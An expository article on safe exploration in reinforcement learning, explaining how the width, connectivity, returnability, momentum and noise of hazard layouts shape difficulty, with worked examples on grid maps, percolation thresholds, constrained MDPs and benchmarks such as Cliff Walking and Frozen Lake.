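# How the layout of hazards determines the difficulty of safe exploration

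## Safe exploration and why the layout of hazards matters

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment while avoiding catastrophic or forbidden outcomes. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent usually finds out what an unfamiliar action does by trying it, and in a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant, some of those trials cause damage.

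The severity of the conflict between exploration and safety depends heavily on where the dangers are. A robot in an open field with one hole can move about at random for a long time with little risk, but a robot on a plank over a ravine cannot. Here, a hazard is a state, or an action in a state, that counts as a safety failure. The hazard layout is the arrangement of hazards among the states, which determines how wide, how long and how connected the safe parts are.

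### The basic vocabulary

At each time step, the agent is in some state (a position on a map, say), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run of limited length from a starting state, after which the agent goes back to the start. The agent usually tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

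To find that policy, the agent has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, gave the example of robots that work among people and should never injure anyone while exploring. Most training at the time took place in simulation, where a crash harms no one, but they expected training to move into the real world because its complexity would be hard to simulate. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, treat the central problem as keeping the agent's behaviour safe throughout learning, even though its performance may be poor during that time.

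Hazards cause problems even for an agent with nothing left to learn. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone permanently destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the detour 80, so an agent that maximises the average trip takes the direct route. But a robot that always does so completes, on average, 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep earning points.

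### The assumption that every mistake is recoverable

Most exploration algorithms favour states and actions that the agent has rarely tried. This works only if the agent can return to earlier states, because it needs many samples of each action to estimate the results and must be able to undo bad choices once it recognises them. The theory therefore assumes that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this property ergodicity; others call such an MDP communicating, which is less ambiguous. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems lack this property. A crashed helicopter cannot fly back to the launch pad, and a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift out.

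In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) showed how regret, the reward a learner forgoes compared with the best policy, depends on the diameter D of an MDP. The diameter is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. With S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm can beat order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in general. Adding a single pit with no way out makes the diameter infinite, so the upper bound no longer guarantees anything.

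*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives strong reason to doubt that a cleverer analysis could rescue the guarantee. It constructs a family of MDPs with diameter 1/ε, in which the best long-run reward per step is 1 for every positive ε but only 1/2 when ε is zero and the diameter is infinite. A learner without prior knowledge has trouble telling a very rare passage from no passage, and no efficient learner can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically in the infinite case.

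*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Theorists avoid this problem by adding assumptions, which Plaut and colleagues sort into a few kinds: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge of what is safe, or it can ask a mentor. Some theorists also judge the agent only on how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck with low reward forever counts as a success, because no action could improve its reward.

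Dividing training into episodes assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats the reset as a way to "forgive" an otherwise irrecoverable mistake. In a simulator, a fall ends only the current episode, and the agent can fall thousands of times during training. On hardware, the first fall may end training altogether. A map that does little harm to an agent exploring it in simulation can therefore be ruinous on hardware.

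Ignoring the problem harms exploration as well as safety. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. An explorer with no safety requirement promptly got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy, while an explorer that had to keep a 0.98 probability of being able to return home reduced it by 7,680. Loosening that requirement to 0.70 raised the reduction to 35,975, so the strict requirement also slowed exploration, though less than having no requirement did.

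### Writing safety into the problem

The usual way to state a safety requirement is to keep a second account beside the reward. Every action in every state carries a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of an episode below a limit b:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected sums of reward and cost over an episode under policy π. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in the episodic form used in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026). The Slater margin is the largest slack that any policy can achieve, $\max_\pi (b - V_c^\pi)$. Ray and colleagues proposed the constrained approach as the standard formalism for safe exploration, but it has competitors. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi,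 Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the constraint.

A designer can encode hazards by assigning a cost of 1 to each step that the agent spends in one, so that the expected cost is the expected number of hazardous steps. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one such step cannot exceed that number, so limiting the expected cost to 0.01 per episode caps the chance of any failure at 1%. Capping the probability does not put the same limit on the expected cost, because an agent that rarely enters a hazard may stay there for many steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that limiting a suitable cost can limit the probability of leaving the safe set, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. They are equivalent when the first failure ends the episode.

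With a larger limit, a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, for a process with a maximum temperature, that a CMDP limits expected cost over many episodes and does not prohibit individual violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which moving left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and moving right stops both. If the expected damage may not exceed c, an optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) each time. With c = 5, this policy meets its limit exactly, but about a third of episodes end with more than five units of damage and about 13% with more than ten. A policy that goes left five times and then stops earns the same expected reward and never exceeds five units of damage.

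### Three safety demands

A CMDP defines what counts as a safe policy, but not when the agent must have one. Readers can easily misread results in this field unless they distinguish three different demands.

The mildest safety requirement applies only to the final policy, the one the agent delivers when learning is over, and does not limit what happens during training. In the relaxed version, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by a small ε. In the exact version, it may not exceed the limit at all. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that when the agent learns with a simulator, the relaxed version needs about as many samples as a problem with no constraint. The exact version inherently needs more, and the number grows as the Slater margin shrinks.

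A stronger demand is that the total violation during learning stay small. Much depends on how one adds it up. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observe that many guarantees let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, so that a learner could break the limit in every second episode and still show a total of zero. Driving very cautiously today does not repair the car that hit a wall yesterday. They therefore add only the excesses, $\sum_k [V_c^{\pi_k} - b]_+$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k and the bracket counts negative values as zero. (Liu and colleagues, in their measure of violation during learning, sum first and discard a negative result afterwards, which permits cancellation.)

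Even without cancellation, calling the total "small" usually means only that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grows like the square root of that number, it is 100 after ten thousand episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the damage accumulates even as the average falls. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between an average chance of catastrophe that goes to zero and a total chance that goes to zero. Only the total chance is of much use when a single failure is final.

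The strictest requirement on whole episodes is that none violate the limit: with high probability, $V_c^{\pi_k} \le b$ holds for every k from the first episode on. An agent that knows nothing cannot guarantee this, because its first policy may be unsafe. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume a baseline policy known to be safe before learning starts, and their algorithm falls back on it when its estimates are still too uncertain. The limit applies to expected cost, so an unlucky run of an acceptable policy can still exceed it unless the limit is zero. Some researchers go further and impose a limit at every step, but Kitamura and colleagues consider that too conservative for some tasks. For example, a drone may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not empty the battery.

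### Four maps

Four small grids serve as running examples. In each, the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, walls block the outer edges where there is no hazard, and reaching a goal cell gives a reward. Entering a hazard gives a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. The agent starts without knowing where the hazards are.

The open field is a ten-by-ten square with a single pit near the middle. The 99 safe cells offer 396 possible moves, of which four, about 1%, lead into the pit. A wrong step nearly always wastes only a little time. Before each move, the agent needs to know only that the next cell is not the pit, and if it is unsure, it can walk around that cell. It may well reach the goal without learning where the pit is, and if it falls in, it can avoid falling again by remembering the location.

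In the cliff-edge layout, the southernmost row of the square is a drop, and the start and goal are at the two ends of the row above. The shortest route is nine moves along the edge, and at every cell on it one of the four moves is fatal. Walking one row further north adds two moves, but a single slip there does no harm. The agent must know where the edge runs, which is one fact if it can infer that the edge is straight and ten if it has to learn about each cell separately.

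The bridge is one cell wide and ten long, with a drop on either side, so there is no safer row further north. It is also the only way from the start to the goal. Of the four moves at each cell, one goes forward, one goes back and two are fatal, so any step to the side ends the episode and loses all the progress made so far. The agent has to know that the next cell is solid before each step forward, and it has no detour when it is unsure. In the terms of the next section, clearance (the distance to the nearest hazard) is at its minimum the whole way.

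The last map has two safe islands, each five cells by five, separated by a channel of hazard one cell wide. The start is on one island and the goal is on the other. A wrong step is fatal only along the shore, but no safe route to the goal exists because every route crosses the channel. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, fully explores the safely reachable region without getting stuck or violating the safety constraint. On this map, that region is the starting island. To go further, the agent needs more than careful exploration, such as a reset that places it on the other island, a new way to cross, or permission to fail.

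All four descriptions assume that the agent gets some warning, such as a noisy reading of the ground next to it. If the agent can find out whether a cell is hazardous only by entering it, every first visit is risky, on the field as much as on the bridge. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about states before visiting them.

The number of hazards does not predict how difficult safe exploration is. About 1% of moves are fatal on the field, just under 3% at the cliff, 5% on the islands and 50% on the bridge, yet a sufficiently careful agent with good sensors can cross the bridge but not the channel. Recent theory supports this. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) hold rewards and transition probabilities fixed and change only the costs. They keep an action only if its own cost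 is acceptable and every state it might lead to still has a safe continuation. The actions they keep form a "safe subgraph", and they prove that any learner's regret must depend on how much returns vary among the policies inside it and how hard it is to rule out the actions outside it. Hazards can speed up learning by closing off a random branch, which leaves the agent less to learn about rewards. They slow learning when they closely resemble safe actions or can be detected only through rare transitions.

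The rest of the subject can be divided into two questions. The first is how many times an agent must fail, and how many samples it must collect, before it has a good policy for a given layout and one of the three demands. The second is which methods can handle a field, a cliff, a bridge or a pair of islands, and what prior knowledge those methods need.

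## How to measure a hazard layout

A useful description of a hazard layout has to cover how wide the safe region is, whether its parts are connected, and whether an agent can return from the places it visits, because the number of hazards does not predict how hard a map is to explore safely. Momentum and noise also matter because they shrink the part of the safe region that the agent can use.

### Width

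The clearance of a state is its distance to the nearest hazard, and the clearance of a path is the smallest clearance along it. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, extend the definition to a whole problem. A start and a goal have clearance ρ if some path between them stays at least ρ from every obstacle. A corridor 2 m wide therefore has a clearance of 1 m, which the agent gets only by keeping to the middle.

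Erosion removes every point closer to a hazard than a chosen distance. An agent that may be wrong about its position by up to 50 cm is safe only in what remains after an erosion of 50 cm. For example, suppose two square rooms, 10 m on a side, are joined by a doorway 2 m wide, and the walls are the hazard. An erosion of 0.9 m leaves two areas 8.2 m across, joined by a strip 20 cm wide, while an erosion of 1.1 m leaves two areas 7.8 m across and no strip. The extra 20 cm removes about a tenth of the remaining floor in each room and cuts the agent off from the other room. In general, a start and a goal stay connected as long as the erosion is smaller than the clearance of the problem, and they separate once it is larger.

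Roboticists get the same result by inflating the obstacles and treating the robot as a point. In *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020) built a set of 300 obstacle maps this way, each 30 cells by 30, for a wheeled robot that takes up five cells by five. They discarded every map on which the inflated obstacles left no path from one side to the other. This is sensible for a navigation test, but it leaves no maps in the set where the start and goal lie in disconnected free areas.

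One weakness of clearance as a measure of difficulty is that it depends only on the path's tightest point. Huang, Su and Au (2025), in *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms*, point out that a path with the greatest possible clearance may still lack room along the rest of its length. On the cliff-edge map, the start and goal both lie next to the drop, so every route between them has a clearance of one cell, the same as the bridge. But on the detour one row further north, only two of the 12 cells are that close to the drop, while on the bridge all ten are. One remedy is to add up the reciprocal of the clearance at each cell along the path, which gives 10 for the bridge and for the walk along the cliff edge, and 7 for the detour.

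Perille and colleagues used five measures. Four are averaged along the path: the distance to the closest obstacle, the visibility (how far the robot can see in eight directions), the dispersion (how often a circular scan switches between blocked and open) and the characteristic dimension (the width of the free space along its tightest axis). They included the characteristic dimension because a long tunnel has good visibility even though it is narrow, and because a robot can be close to an obstacle in an otherwise open space. The fifth measure is tortuosity, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance.

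They then ran two standard planners through the maps 3,000 times and trained a small neural network to predict the travel time per metre from the five measures. In 50 runs of a real robot on five new courses, the measured time rose almost one for one with the prediction. This is decent evidence that geometry predicts difficulty, measured as delay. The predictions are not failure rates for a learner, because both planners could already drive and a run that never reached the goal added only a 30-second penalty.

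No measure of distance captures how sharply the ground changes from safe to unsafe. This sharpness affects how many measurements an agent needs, and a later section covers it.

### Finding a passage when collisions are free

Motion planning is a useful comparison because testing a move that ends in a collision uses only computing time. The planner has a model of the robot and its surroundings, so it can check any configuration (a position together with all the joint angles) for collisions. A common method, the probabilistic roadmap, samples configurations across the space, discards those in collision, and links nearby ones if the straight line between them is free of collisions. It then searches the resulting graph for a route.

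This method can fail to find a narrow passage because samples rarely land in it. To get through a passage with clearance ρ, the graph needs samples close to the whole path. In d dimensions, a ball of radius ρ takes up a share of the volume proportional to $\rho^d$, so the number of samples has to grow in proportion to $\rho^{-d}$. Halving the clearance multiplies the required number by about four in the plane and by about 64 for a robot with six joints. Tsao and colleagues proved that any choice of samples that works on every problem with the given clearance must grow at this rate, and that in four or fewer dimensions a constant multiple of this number is enough.

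The number of samples needed grows quickly as the dimension rises and the clearance shrinks. In a four-dimensional space of side 1 with a clearance of 0.1, fewer than 82 samples cannot guarantee a path, and about 20,000 always do. In six dimensions with a clearance of 0.05, the corresponding figures are about 786,000 and 567 million. A five-dimensional maze with passages 0.01 wide needs at least 9.2 billion samples. The wide gaps between the lower and upper figures show that these bounds are loose in high dimensions, and any particular maze may need far fewer samples than the worst one.

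Experiments confirm that narrow passages are difficult for sampling-based planners. Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023), in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, tested a range of planners on six problems with narrow passages, such as a disc that must pass through a slit in a wall. They ran each planner 100 times, with a time limit of up to five minutes. The two best planners succeeded almost every time on three of the six problems. Replacing random samples with a regular grid does not remove the difficulty, because a coarse grid misses the passage and a fine one takes a lot of computation to search.

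Distributing samples unevenly is more promising. *Selective Densification for Rapid Motion Planning in High Dimensions with Narrow Passages* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches a sparse set of samples first and moves to denser sets only where the sparse one has no path through. It outperformed several leading planners in simulated problems with up to 14 dimensions.

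The difficulty of a passage depends only partly on its width. Salzman, Hemmer and Halperin (2012), in *On the Power of Manifold Samples in Exploring Configuration Spaces*, compare two passages through a three-dimensional space: a tunnel with a cross-section of ε by ε, and a flat slot of thickness ε² that is wide in its other two directions. Both have a volume of about ε², so a random point is equally likely to land in either. To tell them apart, Salzman and colleagues define the k-clearance of a passage as the radius of the largest k-dimensional disc that fits at every point along the best path, if the disc can turn as it moves. The dimension of the passage is the largest k for which this radius is much larger than the ordinary clearance. The tunnel is one-dimensional because only a line segment can be that large inside it, while the slot is two-dimensional because it has room for a wide,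 flat disc.

The difference matters for a planner that samples whole lines or planes, because a random line is far more likely to cross a slot than a tunnel. In one test, a C-shaped robot had to fit around a square one, and the passage was a four-dimensional part of a six-dimensional space. The planner that sampled lines and planes gained an advantage as the fit became tighter. It was ten times faster on the tightest version that every planner solved, and the roadmap planners ran out of memory on tighter ones.

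The dimension of a passage also determines how many of an agent's moves are dangerous. On a three-dimensional grid, an agent has six possible moves. Four of them are fatal in a tunnel one cell wide, but only two are fatal in a slot one cell thick. An agent that moves at random is therefore twice as likely to die on each move in the tunnel, even though the tunnel and the slot have the same clearance.

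The sample counts themselves do not apply to safe exploration, because a planner can test a configuration anywhere, whereas an agent can try only those next to its current one. This restriction helps an agent that is already inside a corridor, since it can follow the corridor. But a physical robot may not survive its first collision, while a planner can discard a billion colliding samples without harm.

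### Connection

An agent can use a wide region only if it can reach it. Percolation theory describes when this is possible if hazards are scattered at random. Suppose each cell of a very large square grid is safe with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent moves north, south, east or west. As p increases, the safe cells change from small separate patches to a connected region that stretches across the map. The change is abrupt, and on an infinite grid it happens at a single value of p, the percolation threshold.

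No exact formula is known for this grid's threshold. *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011) collects five decades of estimates, which start at 0.48 in 1960 and settle at 0.592746. The safe cells of a large random map therefore split into small, separate regions once fewer than about 59% of cells are safe. On a small map the change is more gradual, and near the threshold chance determines whether the safe cells connect across the map. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a standard test environment in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it, makes 80% of the cells safe on its random maps, well above the threshold.

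The threshold depends on how the agent moves, so allowing a new kind of move can connect a map without changing its hazards. Malarz and Galam's *Square lattice site percolation at increasing ranges of neighbor interactions* reports that the threshold drops to about 0.407 if diagonal moves are also allowed. The thresholds with and without diagonal moves add up to 1 because hazards that touch only at their corners still block an agent that cannot move diagonally. That agent can no longer cross the map once chains of hazards touching at sides or corners span it, which happens when hazards fill 40.7% of the cells. *Lower limit of percolation threshold on a square lattice with complex neighborhoods* (2025) gives a threshold of 0.115 for an agent that can jump to any cell within about three cells, over whatever lies between.

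A map just above the threshold is connected but hard to cross. *Correlated Percolation* (2016) describes the structure of the connected region. Part of it consists of dead ends. The rest contains loops joined by single links, and cutting any one of these links splits the region in two. These links, or bridges, arise by chance in random maps. Near the threshold, the number of single links between two points grows as a power of the distance between them. In the plane that power is 3/4, so points 16 times as far apart have about eight times as many single links between them. Porto, Bunde and Havlin note in *Distribution of Dangling Ends on the Incipient Percolation Cluster* that the dead ends and the connecting part both slow down a random walker.

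Requiring the agent to keep a margin around hazards makes the cells it can use less likely to connect. Suppose 80% of a map's cells are safe and the agent must avoid every cell that touches a hazard, even at a corner. It can then use a cell only if that cell and its eight neighbours are all safe, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%. On a large map, the usable cells will almost certainly be split into disconnected groups.

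All these figures are based on independently placed hazards, but real hazards are seldom independent. A river, a cliff or the wall of a reactor forms a continuous line. The map with two islands is 91% safe but has no safe route, because its five hazard cells form a line. The 59% threshold is useful for checking randomly generated test maps but is a poor guide to any particular place.

### The way back

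So far, we have assumed that a path works equally well in both directions, but many real moves are harder or impossible to reverse. A dead end is a state in which the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, such as a car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed. A state has returnability if the agent can get from it back to known safe states by a safe route. A state can lack returnability without being a dead end, since a rover at the bottom of a crater may sit there unharmed for years.

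Dead ends and returnable states are both easy to compute on a known map with predictable moves. An algorithm can find the dead ends by marking every hazard, then repeatedly marking every state from which all actions lead to marked states, until nothing changes. It can find the returnable states by starting from home and working backwards, adding each safe state that has a move into the set. On the four example maps, the agent can reverse every safe move, so there are no dead ends and it can return home from every safe cell it can reach. Adding a ledge that the agent can jump down but not climb would change that, even with no new hazards.

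The agent can also close off its own way back. *Loss of Percolation Transition in the Presence of Simple Tracer-Media Interactions* (2022) simulates a random walker that can push obstacles out of its path. Where obstacles are dense, it gets further than a walker that cannot push. But it shuts itself in even at obstacle densities below 40.7%, where an ordinary walker on a large map could roam without limit.

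An agent that does not know the map has a harder problem, and Moldovan and Abbeel gave it a precise form. The agent has a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities P. It leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time T somebody calls it back, after which it follows a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

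$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state at the recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent ever gets home and 0 otherwise. The condition requires the agent to get home with probability at least δ, averaged over everything it is unsure about. Ergodicity is the assumption that every mistake is recoverable, and this condition requires it only in part and only with a chosen probability.

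Moldovan and Abbeel rejected three simpler definitions of safety. The first lists the safe states and forbids the rest. It fails in their counter-example because the same state and action belong both to a policy that gets home with a probability of 0.8 and to one that is certain to end in a trap. Safety there depends on what the agent does next, and how often. The second definition requires each possible world to contain some way home. This fails if the way home is to the left in one world and to the right in the other, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. The third averages the possible worlds into a single model and checks safety there. This fails if, for example, the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be open or locked for good. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home, although the real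 agent has an even chance of being trapped.

Under the correct definition, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use an approximation. They plan in the averaged model but subtract a penalty at every step, which grows with the uncertainty about where an action leads. The result is a lower bound on the true probability of getting home. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest bound, then the exploration policy that gathers the most information while keeping the bound above δ. After every step it updates the belief and plans again.

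The tests used grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and on entering a square it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one test, a step east was safe with a probability of 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. An agent that required certainty did not take the step, although going east was expected to reveal much more of the map. An agent with a looser requirement took it, even though the approximation doubled the estimated risk. A standard agent that sought out unfamiliar squares without a safety requirement got stuck before it had seen the whole map. On randomly generated grids, adding the safety requirement increased the share of squares the agent uncovered.

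In the Mars simulation, the rover reduced its uncertainty by about 65% more with a required return probability of 0.90 than with 0.98. At 1.0 it could not explore at all. Checking safety in the averaged model, without the penalty, did as badly as ignoring safety, even with a requirement of 0.98. The safe version took about 6 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 for the unsafe one. These results come from a single patch of terrain. The rover also started with an orbital height map, so the results show how useful returnability is to an agent that already knows roughly what the terrain looks like.

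SafeMDP, a later algorithm that explores outward from a known safe region, also uses returnability. Other methods learn to recognise dead ends from past failures.

### Momentum

An agent that drifts sideways at speed v and can brake at rate a travels another $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², that is 1 m. If the agent may drift at this speed in either direction, it loses 1 m on each side of a corridor, so a corridor 3 m wide has only 1 m of usable width. If the controller also reacts a tenth of a second late, the agent loses another 20 cm on each side and has 60 cm left. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so without the reaction delay, slowing to 1 m/s widens the usable part to 2.5 m, while at about 2.45 m/s the corridor has no usable width.

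An agent can stand safely in the lost strips, which are dead ends only if it is moving towards the edge too fast to stop. A map of the hazards therefore needs to include velocity as well as position, and a survey of the ground covers only the states in which the agent is at rest.

Higher speed can even disconnect a map. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, analysed a bird that flies through an endless random forest and cannot stop. They proved that there is a critical speed above which the bird almost surely hits a tree eventually, even if it knows where every tree is and plans perfectly. Below that speed, an endless collision-free path almost surely exists. In their simplest model, the bird has a constant forward speed and a limited sideways speed, so it can only reach places within a cone ahead of it. The cone is 90 degrees wide when the two speeds are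 equal and about 23 degrees wide when the forward speed is five times as high. As the cone narrows, fewer gaps between the trees connect to further gaps, until at the critical speed no endless chain of gaps remains. This is the percolation threshold again, reached by raising speed instead of density. A bird that sees only the nearest trees may crash at lower speeds too, since it can choose a gap that leads to a dead end.

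Limits on movement also make planning harder for an agent that knows the map. *Complexity of Planning* (Solovey, 2020) reports that finding the shortest path among obstacles in the plane is easy for a point that can turn freely but NP-hard for a vehicle with a limited turning rate.

### Noise

An agent with perfect knowledge and no momentum can still fall if its movements are unreliable. Suppose that on each step the agent has a 1% chance of being pushed one cell to the left or right before it moves. On a bridge 20 cells long and one cell wide, any push is fatal, so even an agent that makes no mistakes falls with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

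On a bridge three cells wide instead of one, a single push from the centre is harmless, and the walker uses the next step to return. It falls only if it is pushed outward again during that step, which has a probability of 0.5%. The expected number of pushes during the crossing is about 0.2, so the risk of falling is about 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.1%. A walker who carries on along the edge instead of stepping back has a risk of about 0.8%. The two extra cells cut the risk by a factor of about 180, but only if the walker returns to the centre after a push.

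Test environments can be much noisier than this. In Gymnasium's FrozenLake, on the default slippery setting, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. At that rate, a walker who always aimed straight ahead would cross a bridge 20 cells long and one cell wide about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

These risks are different from the risk a learner runs because it does not know where the hazards are. A layout's unavoidable risk is the failure probability of the best policy for an agent that knows the whole map. Any risk above that is the risk of ignorance, which is the only part that falls as the agent learns. A learner that dies on 20% of its crossings of the one-cell bridge has almost nothing left to learn about safety, whereas nearly all its deaths would be avoidable if it died at the same rate on the three-cell bridge.

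*Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds* (Bilaï Biloa and Pierre-Louis, 2026) also separates the effect of noise from the effect of knowledge. In its model, a particle steers towards a target on a 65-by-65 grid while random motion knocks it about, and scattered traps hold it for R times as long as an ordinary cell. If the trap positions are unknown, the best policy is the same as on a grid without traps, so comparing it with the best policy for known positions shows how much that knowledge changes the best directions. A single trap changes the best direction only in nearby cells when steering is strong, but across much of the grid when steering is weak compared with the noise. With weak steering, the two policies differ most when traps make up about 1/(R+1) of the cells, which is about 1% if R is 100, and they become more alike as traps are added beyond that. This is only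 suggestive about fatal hazards, because the traps only delay the particle and the comparison counts changed directions, not time saved. Still, it is a reason to doubt that knowing the map matters most where hazards are densest.

Unavoidable risk also limits which safety requirements make sense. If the expected number of failures must stay below 0.01 per episode, even a perfect walker can attempt the one-cell bridge in only about one episode in 18.

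## Cliffs, bridges and islands as test environments

Researchers usually test safe exploration on a few standard maps. The maps differ in layout, but also in what a failure does to the agent, how reliably the agent moves and how much it can sense in advance. A method may therefore do well on a map because the failure rule is lenient rather than because it can handle the layout.

### Cliff Walking

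Cliff Walking comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, and Gymnasium includes a current version. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, and a route one row further up takes 15.

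The map is well known because two similar algorithms learn different routes on it. Q-learning and SARSA both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate a little towards the reward r they have just received plus an estimate of what will follow from the next state s′:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

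$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Q-learning computes the estimate as if the agent will take the best available action in the next state. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it picks it at random.

Suppose the agent explores by moving in a random direction 10% of the time. On the edge, one of the four directions leads off the cliff, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step and about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of falling somewhere along the ten cells. Every fall forces another attempt, so the agent falls about 0.29 times per episode and loses about 29 points, more than twice what it loses from the walk. One row further up, a fall usually takes two random downward moves in a row, which happens on about 0.6% of crossings, and the route is only two moves longer.

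Q-learning ignores this risk because it calculates its estimates as if the agent's next move will be the best one. It values an edge cell five moves from the goal at −5, however often the agent falls from there. The agent therefore learns the edge route and keeps falling for as long as it explores. In SARSA, the falls lower the estimates for the edge cells, so the agent learns a route further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

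Q-learning does better if only the final policy counts, because the edge route is the shortest possible and is perfectly safe once the agent stops making random moves. When failures during learning count, SARSA does better because it keeps away from the edge. But it does so in response to the agent's own random moves. If these gradually die out, SARSA also ends up on the edge, which becomes the better route once random moves make up somewhat less than 1% of all moves. Both algorithms have to fall off the cliff to learn that it is there. At 0.29 falls per episode, a Q-learner on the edge route falls about 145 times in 500 episodes, which is possible only because the environment returns it to the start after each fall.

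SARSA can take a detour because the cliff is on only one side. If the path were one cell wide with a drop on both sides, the same random moves would cause a fall on about 40% of crossings, and SARSA would have no safer row to use.

Gymnasium has since added a slippery version. According to EnvPool's *toy text*, each move in it goes in the intended direction or in either perpendicular direction, with equal probability. A step along the edge therefore has a one-in-three chance of ending in a fall. An agent that knows the map can still always avoid falling, because it cannot slip backwards. When it is next to the cliff, it can aim directly away and will move either away or along the edge. This fails on a slippery bridge one cell wide, where aiming away from one drop means aiming at the other. It works again on a bridge two cells wide, where the agent can always aim at the other column and rely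 on slips to move it along the bridge.

### Frozen Lake

Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* has the same slip rule by default. Its two built-in maps are a four-by-four grid with four holes and an eight-by-eight grid with ten. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Falling into a hole ends the episode without a penalty, so until the agent first reaches the goal, it gets the same reward for stepping into a hole as for stepping onto solid ice.

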